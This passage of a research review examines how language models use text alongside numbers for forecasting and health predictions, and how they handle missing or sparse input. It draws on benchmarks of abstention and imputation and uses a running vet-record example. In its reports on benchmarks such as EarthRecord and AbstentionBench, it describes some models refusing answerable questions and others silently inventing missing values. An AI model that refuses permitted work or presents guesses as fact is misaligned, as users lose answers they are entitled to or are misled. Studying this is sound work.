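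The abstract reports improvements of up to 12%, but CoCo's average error was only 2.2% lower than that of TiRex1, the best forecaster without text. The fairest estimate of the text's contribution is 2.6%, which is how much lower CoCo's error was than that of the Chronos2 version trained on the same series without text. Simply converting the text into numbers and feeding them to the untrained Chronos2 made its forecasts worse.

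The average combines gains and losses. Ram and colleagues sorted the forecasts by how much the text had helped the language model when it forecast alone. CoCo beat Chronos2 where the text had helped, but where the text had misled the language model, CoCo did worse than Chronos2 did without any text. That gap was largest when the language model's repeated forecasts agreed. A misleading article can lead the model to the same wrong forecast each time, so agreement doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate.

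CoCo also beat GPT-5, which is newer than GPT-4o, in 21 of 30 settings that used news articles. Its advantage over general models therefore lasted into the next generation, though a 2026 model might narrow it.

#### When the text decides the outcome

The ranking changed on the tasks from *Context is Key*. The full CoCo system scored 0.256, barely better than Chronos2 without text at 0.265. CoCo's language model did much better alone, scoring 0.161 when it reasoned before answering. Even before the special training, reasoning had improved its score from 0.358 to 0.189.

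This makes sense for the cash machine. Once a language model is told about the closure, its forecast for those days is zero, and a specialist model that uses past withdrawals can only make that forecast less accurate. Combining the two models is more useful when past values and text each contain part of the answer, as with oil prices. A language model that reasons is probably the better choice when a known event determines what will happen.

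### Turning the readings into prose

*TimeSRL* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests replacing the numbers with words, whereas the experiments so far used both. A language model reads 14 days of data from phones and wearables, such as sleep, movement and screen use, and writes a summary. It then predicts the person's score on a short anxiety or depression questionnaire from the summary alone.

Both questionnaires are scored from 0 to 6. The table gives the average error in points on two datasets, GLOBEM and College Experience. The trained models and the linear regression, a simple statistical method, were tested only on people who were not in their training data.

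| Method | GLOBEM, anxiety | GLOBEM, depression | College, anxiety | College, depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, from the numbers | 1.37 | 1.63 | 1.58 | 1.70 |
| GPT-5, from its summary | 1.66 | 1.92 | 1.82 | 2.22 |
| Qwen3-4B, from the numbers | 2.19 | 2.87 | 2.36 | 3.25 |
| Qwen3-4B, from its summary | 3.42 | 4.20 | 3.94 | 4.58 |
| Trained Qwen3-4B, from the numbers | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
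| Trained Qwen3-4B, from its summary | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.08 | 1.13 |
| Linear regression | 1.35 | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.17 |

Without training, the summary made every prediction worse. For one student whose true anxiety score was 1, GPT-5's summary focused on short nights, late phone use and days spent at home, and included little about the calmer periods. GPT-5 predicted 4 from this summary, and the untrained Qwen model predicted 6. As with the staged summaries of long documents described earlier, the prediction step can't recover information that the summary left out.

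Training reversed the effect when Fan and colleagues rewarded the model for accurate final predictions, which taught it to write summaries that supported them. For the same student, the trained model wrote about 1,500 words instead of about 500, separated stable habits from isolated bad days, and predicted 1. This training needs many examples with known scores. Most of the improvement came from the training rather than the summaries. Learning to predict directly from the numbers cut Qwen's anxiety error on GLOBEM from 2.19 to 1.34, and adding the summary step lowered it to 1.24.

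GPT-5 did worse than linear regression in all four columns, so a simple statistical model is worth trying first when past data with known outcomes are available. It takes almost no compute and provides a baseline for the language model to beat.

### Choosing which readings to show

A watch can record dozens of measures for years, far more data than a model needs to answer one question. *Query-Conditioned Graph Retrieval for Contextualized LLM Reasoning in Personalized Wearable Data* (Lu, Abbasian and Rahmani, May 2026) describes a method called Wearable As Graph (WAG) that selects the relevant measures. Each point in the graph is a measure, such as sleep or heart rate, and each link is weighted by how closely two measures are related.

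The long-term weight of a link combines general medical knowledge, patterns across many users and the user's own history. When a question arrives, a language model identifies the measures and dates it concerns and rates how open it is, from 0 to 1. "Do you think I am stressed?" is fairly closed, while asking for possible reasons for the stress is open. WAG then adds a short-term weight for each related measure:

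short-term weight = (2*η* − 1)*ζ* + (1 − *η*)

Here *η* is the openness and *ζ* is how far the measure has recently moved from the user's average, in standard deviations. If sleep has moved 0.9 standard deviations, its short-term weight for a completely open question is 0.9, so WAG is likely to include it as a possible cause. For a completely closed question, the weight is 0.1. The program blends the short-term and long-term weights and gives the language model the highest-ranked measures, with background information about them.

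The researchers generated 10,341 questions from four datasets and had a language model rank three answers to each. The baseline answer came from a model given the relevant personal data but no background knowledge. Ordinary retrieval added information about the measures named in the question, and WAG added related measures as well.

| Method | Average rank, from 1 (best) to 3 | Share of questions ranked first |
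|---|---|---|
| Personal data only | 2.57 to 2.66 | 5% to 6% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 1.95 to 2.01 | 23% to 25% |
| WAG | 1.39 to 1.43 | 70% to 71% |

The ranges cover the four datasets. Three students with medical backgrounds ranked answers to 100 of the questions and put the methods in the same order, although they often disagreed about individual answers.

These are preferences, and Lu and colleagues did not check whether the answers were factually correct. An answer that discusses more measures can seem more insightful even if some of its explanations are wrong. The experiment also never gave the model all of a user's data, so it doesn't test whether selecting readings works better than supplying everything. It does give some reason to think background knowledge and related measures make answers more useful to readers, especially for open questions.

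### Accurate predictions and false statements

Prediction error is a poor measure of hallucination. If a model forecasts 40 withdrawals from a cash machine and customers make 55, the forecast is wrong, but the context didn't contain the number 55. The model has invented a fact only if it presents its estimate as something already known. If the context says the machine will be closed and the model still forecasts 40 withdrawals, it contradicts the text, which is a failure of faithfulness. The *Context is Key* score penalises both kinds of error, but you can't tell from a single average how many of each occurred.

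A prediction can also be right when the explanation is false. In *Health-LLM*, GPT-3.5 correctly predicted one user's readiness score of 5 but described the resting heart rates as missing, although the prompt listed them. For another user, Gemini-Pro correctly predicted no sleep disorder, but its explanation put the average sleep efficiency at 55% and described this as above the recommended 85%.

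Adding text could therefore lower prediction error while the number of false statements stays the same or rises. None of these studies counted false statements with and without the added text. A program could do part of this counting by comparing each numerical claim in the explanation with the readings and the stated limits. In Gemini-Pro's answer, the program would accept the claim that 8.7 hours of sleep falls between 7 and 9 hours and reject the claim that 55% is above 85%.

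## What does a model do when the input is sparse or has gaps?

Language models often fill a gap in the input with a plausible value and present it as fact. In 2025, leading models gave definite answers to many questions that lacked a necessary detail. In one test from late 2026, most models reliably recognised missing evidence, although some of them also declined questions they could have answered. Even a two-line record can be enough if it contains the answer.

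### Four kinds of sparse input

Suppose a vet keeps a record for Bella, a six-year-old Labrador. The record could be sparse in several ways, and a model should answer differently in each case.

| Kind of input | Example | Could more context exist? | A good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short but complete record | The record gives the date of Bella's last vaccination, and her owner asks for it | Yes, but the question doesn't need it | Gives the date |
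| Missing value | The weight field is blank | Usually, since an older record may have it or someone can weigh her | Points out the gap and labels any estimate as one |
| Too few observations | The record has two weights, and the owner asks if she is gaining weight steadily | Only if the vet has older weights; otherwise the owner has to wait for new ones | Gives both weights and explains that two can't establish a steady trend |
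| Missing condition | The owner asks for the dose of a drug that depends on weight, without giving her weight | Yes, and the owner may know it | Asks for the weight or gives a formula |

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a question as answerable if the context supports exactly one valid answer. By this definition, the length of the context doesn't determine whether a question is answerable. The vaccination question has one answer however short the record is, but the dose question has many possible answers because the dose depends on Bella's weight, which the record doesn't give.

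Sometimes a model has a better response to a gap than refusing. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with a reward of 1 for asking for the missing detail, 0.6 for giving a formula and 0.3 for abstaining. They deducted 0.3 points for an openly stated assumption and 1 for a silent invention. This ranking reflects the researchers' preferences, and a different one might suit a program that runs overnight, when nobody can answer a question. If the missing fact may be elsewhere in a collection, a system can first look for it with the sufficiency checks and repeated searches described earlier.

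### Filling in missing table values

Statisticians have long used programs to estimate missing values in tables. In March 2026, Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation*, compared five language models with six such programs. They used 20 public datasets, such as the well-known Iris measurements of flowers, and nine synthetic ones, whose columns had no real-world meaning. They removed 5%, 10% or 20% of the values in three ways:

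- **Missing completely at random:** every value was equally likely to disappear.
- **Missing at random:** the chance depended on another column, as if a vet weighed older dogs less often.
- **Missing not at random:** the chance depended on the value itself, with high values more likely to disappear.

The models received 40 rows and 10 columns at a time. The table compares the two best language models with two of the strongest traditional methods. MICE repeatedly predicts each column from the others, and missForest does the same with decision trees. The error is the root mean square error divided by the column's range. If dogs' weights range from 5 to 45 kg, an error of 0.2 means the estimates are typically off by about 8 kg. The figures for public data are averages over the three proportions of missing values.

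| Data and kind of gap | Gemini 3.0 Flash | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | MICE | missForest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, completely at random | 0.169 | 0.172 | 0.226 | 0.217 |
| Public, at random | 0.215 | 0.182 | 0.245 | 0.253 |
| Public, not at random | 0.322 | 0.358 | 0.447 | 0.437 |
| Synthetic, completely at random | 0.208 | 0.225 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| Synthetic, at random | 0.239 | 0.257 | 0.160 | 0.224 |
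| Synthetic, not at random | 0.422 | 0.433 | 0.429 | 0.425 |

Both language models beat the traditional methods on the public data. On the synthetic data, MICE had the lowest error for two kinds of gap, and the result for the third was nearly a tie. Errors varied widely across the nine synthetic datasets, so the smaller differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

The reversal suggests that the models relied more on their training than on the rows in the prompt. The synthetic tables were not harder in general. When values were missing at random, MICE's error fell from 0.245 on public data to 0.160 on synthetic data, while Claude's rose from 0.182 to 0.257. A model working mainly from the supplied rows should also have done better on the synthetic tables.

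The design also made recall easy, because the team chose the public datasets by asking Gemini to list some and included the dataset's name in the prompt. But recall of exact rows is only one possible explanation. A model that knows long petals tend to be wide can use the column names to fill gaps without having seen the table before. The synthetic tables may also contain the simple mathematical relationships that suit MICE. Traditional methods also beat the language models on some famous public datasets, including German Credit, a result the team attributes to the large number of columns.

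Mangussi and colleagues extend their conclusion to private data, but they did not test any. A clinic's private table has meaningful column names but rows that no model has been trained on, so results for it might fall somewhere in between.

The study also can't show whether a model would leave a gap blank if allowed to, because the prompt banned blanks and "NaN" in the output. The study measured hallucination as the share of cases in which a model failed to return a valid table after repeated attempts, which was 15% for GPT-4.1 Nano and zero for Gemini and Claude. This mostly measures formatting, since a valid table can still contain invented numbers. As with forecasts, an estimate is a hallucination only if the table presents it as a known value, so a program that fills gaps should add a column that marks the estimates.

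### Noticing that a condition is missing

The question about Bella's dose is based on an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test that combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some lack a detail needed to answer them, and others have no known answer, so more context wouldn't help with those. Models recognised nearly all the questions with no known answer in one dataset, but almost never abstained when they should have on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters performed about equally well overall.

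Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. On questions the models should have declined to answer, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even in mathematics and science. Giving one of them more tokens for reasoning raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention either did not improve or got worse. The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, both now old, and the responses were judged by a small Llama model that agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

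A system prompt that described when not to answer made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without causing many more unnecessary refusals. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that the prompt makes models better at reasoning about uncertainty.

Such instructions can also lower accuracy on answerable questions. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026), a small Gemma model's accuracy on these questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2% when it had to label each question as one to answer, ask about or reject before responding. That was one prompt on one model, but it is a good reason to test an instruction on answerable questions too.

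### Seeing the gap and answering anyway

A model can mention a missing detail in its reasoning and still give a definite answer. Gu and colleagues measured this in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model, which at first abstained on 21.1% of questions with missing information. After training on such questions, it identified the gap in 77.8% of them but abstained on only 63.6%, so it identified the gap and answered anyway in at least 14% of them. The researchers then trained models to state whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it wasn't. These models almost always abstained once they had identified a gap.

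Ordinary reasoning training helps explain the habit, because it usually rewards only correct final answers. Tong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way on complete problems. Its score on GSM8K math problems rose from 83.7% to 93.9%, but its score for handling missing conditions fell from 22.8 to 8.7. When about 30% of the training problems lacked a condition and the model was rewarded for asking about it or giving a formula, it scored 91.5% on GSM8K and 51.7 for handling missing conditions. Some of the improvement in handling missing conditions is to be expected, because the training reward and the test score used the same categories of response.

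Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, describe the error differently. If a model assumes that Bella weighs 30 kg and multiplies correctly, it has correctly answered a question about a 30 kg dog, which nobody asked. Their method looks for this kind of substitution:

1. The model reasons about the question.
2. A model reconstructs the question from the reasoning alone.
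3. Three automatic checks compare the reconstruction with the original.
4. If most of them find that the two differ, the system abstains.

In Bella's case, the reconstruction would contain a weight that the original lacks. The method decided better when to abstain than all five alternatives in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset.

### Rewarding shorter reasoning

If a model has noticed that a detail is missing, further reasoning gives it more chances to invent one. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the gap. In September 2026 they reported a training reward that discourages the rest:

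reward = 0.5 + 0.5*a* − 0.5(*n* − *k*)/*n*

Here *a* is 1 if the final response is right and 0 if not, *n* is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and *k* is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. Suppose a model first mentions the gap in sentence 10 and correctly abstains. It earns about 0.92 if it stops reasoning after 12 sentences and about 0.63 if it continues to 40.

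The team trained four small models, three with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, and compared this reward with two simpler ones.

| Training reward | Reasoning tokens, unanswerable questions | Reasoning tokens, answerable questions | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 1,261 | 1,055 | – |
| Right responses only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points |
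| Right responses, with a penalty for length | 243 | 275 | −9 points |
| Right responses, with a penalty for reasoning past the gap | 591 | 689 | −3 points |

The new reward shortened reasoning by 44% on average. The abstract reports that abstention improved by 14.7% on average, but the results section gives 0.175, or 17.5 percentage points. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Training on unanswerable questions may explain most of the improvement, since they made up about 60% of the training mix for all three methods. Shorter reasoning was probably not the main cause, because rewarding only right responses also clearly raised abstention while leaving the reasoning almost as long as before. The new reward's clearer benefit is that it saves tokens with less loss of accuracy than a simple length penalty. The prompt also warned the models that information might be missing, so the results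 may not apply to prompts without a warning.

### How current frontier models score

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) reports results for three commercial models on mathematics problems from AbstentionBench that lacked a necessary detail. GPT-5.2 abstained on 67.9% of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 each abstained on 62.3%. None abstained on a problem it could have answered. The paper doesn't give the number of problems, but the percentages fit a sample of 53, in which case GPT-5.2 led by only three problems. The rate also depends on the questions. On Gu and colleagues' problems, a group of open and commercial models abstained only 19% to 41% of the time.

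*EarthRecord* (2026), a November test of questions about satellite images, includes newer models. It has 12 questions with insufficient evidence, and each model tried each one three times, for 36 attempts per model. It also has recognition questions, which are answerable, so abstaining on them counts as an error.

| Model | Correct abstentions, out of 36 | Abstained on recognition questions |
|---|---|---|
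| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 5.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 38.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36 | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra's perfect score is less impressive than Claude Opus 5.5's score of 35 because Astra also declined many questions that had answers. Astra declined 25 recognition questions on all three attempts, and Opus answered 12 of those correctly every time. Astra had mostly not looked at an image when it declined a recognition question, so some of these abstentions came from stopping early.

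Astra showed the same tendency in an October 2026 test of multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. It abstained 63% of the time when the right answer was among the options and about 74% when a wrong option had replaced it (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*). Claude Fable 5.1's abstention rate rose by a similar 10.8 points, but the average rise across eight models was only 5 points. The test removes the right answer but leaves the information in the question unchanged, so it measures a different skill from noticing a missing weight.

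### Does thin input by itself cause invention?

Sparse input alone does not seem to make models invent facts. In the tests by Kochelka and colleagues described earlier, models turned short records into sentences, and their output became less faithful as the records gained facts. The models only had to state what was in the record, so they had less to get right when it held a single fact.

Some evidence from models that describe pictures supports the other side. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) varied how many sentences of a four-sentence prompt described the image. The model hallucinated more when the description was less complete. But the prompts also included a request for any further detail, however unimportant, which may have led the model to keep adding details after it had described everything it could identify clearly.

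A more likely cause is a request for more text than the facts can fill. If Bella's record contains three facts and the vet asks for an 800-word report, the model has to repeat itself, add general remarks about Labradors or invent details. A direct test would keep the three facts the same and change only the requested length.

The closest evidence comes from summaries of much longer sources. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon et al., 2025) tested four models from 2024 on summarising texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, in either 100 to 200 words or up to 30% of the source's length. Most of the models were least faithful near the end of their summaries, and the drop was larger in long summaries. For the longest Wikipedia articles, Llama-3.1-8B's faithfulness score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth of a long summary to 0.61 in the last. Mistral 7B showed no consistent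 decline. News summaries written by people did not get worse towards the end, so the pattern isn't inherent to summarising.

As the summaries grew longer, most models attended more to their own earlier text, which may explain the decline. These sources contained plenty of material, so the models could reach the requested length without inventing anything. The decline might start much sooner with a source that contains only three facts, but the experiment didn't test this.

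*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones. Asking for a longer answer may not cause errors, since a hard question could make an answer both longer and more likely to be wrong. Still, there is no harm in setting a maximum length without a minimum and telling the model to stop when it has used the facts.

### A record with two blank fields

Suppose Bella's vet has prescribed prednisone at 5 mg per kilogram of body weight, and her weight and allergies are blank. A program could write the record in three ways:

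```
Fields omitted
patient: Bella, breed: Labrador, age_years: 6,
prescribed: prednisone 5 mg/kg

Marked "NaN"
patient: Bella, breed: Labrador, age_years: 6,
weight_kg: NaN, allergies: NaN,
prescribed: prednisone 5 mg/kg

Marked "not recorded"
patient: Bella, breed: Labrador, age_years: 6,
weight_kg: not recorded, allergies: not recorded,
prescribed: prednisone 5 mg/kg
```

**Omitting the fields** gives the model no sign that anything is missing. It can still infer that it needs a weight, because the dose depends on one. Omitting the allergies is more dangerous, because nothing in the prescription mentions them and a model might respond as if Bella has none.

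**"NaN"** stands for "not a number", and software often uses it for missing data. It shows that a field exists but has no usable value, without showing why. The vet may never have weighed Bella, or a program may have lost the figure. "NaN" can even replace a real answer. Recent versions of pandas, a common Python tool for handling tables, treat the word "None" as missing by default, so if the vet typed "None" because Bella has no known allergies, the model could receive "NaN".

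"Not recorded" shows the model that the vet's record has no entry for the weight, which may still be available by asking the owner or weighing the animal. Other labels, such as "none known", "test pending" and "not applicable", can then keep their own meanings. A program should use each label only when it is true. If nobody knows why the field is blank, "missing, reason unknown" is more accurate.

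"Not recorded" is the best default because of what the words mean, but there is little evidence for choosing it. Mangussi and colleagues did not compare ways of marking gaps in the input, and Kirichenko and colleagues tested questions that left the detail out. A developer could run the same records in all three versions and count how often the model invents a weight or assumes there are no allergies.

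With any of these versions, a good answer is that the dose in milligrams is five times Bella's weight in kilograms, that the record doesn't give her weight, and that someone needs to weigh her first. It should also mention that the record has no information about allergies.

#### When background makes a guess look better

A developer might add a breed guide, which gives the usual weight of an adult Labrador as 25 to 36 kg. The model could then assume Bella weighs 30 kg and recommend 150 mg. That answer looks better supported than a guess without the guide, but the guide contains no information about Bella. If she weighs 22 kg, the right dose is 110 mg, and the recommendation is 36% too high.

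Madiraju's experiments suggest that giving a model a usable number can make it less likely to point out missing information. Madiraju added an unsupported statement to questions that lacked a necessary quantity. For example, one model said it couldn't work out the total without financial information when the added statement was that Jones was born in Ohio, which was useless for the calculation, but answered $42 when the statement was that Jones sold each item for $3. Four models with up to 26 billion parameters pointed out the missing information 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the statement was usable.

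The breed guide creates a similar opportunity because it supplies a number that fits the formula. This is only an analogy, since accepting a price that the user states is often reasonable, and Madiraju did not test general background.

Background could still help a model notice that a recorded weight of 300 kg must be a mistake. The prompt should label the guide as general information about Labradors and require any figure for Bella's weight to come from her record or her owner.
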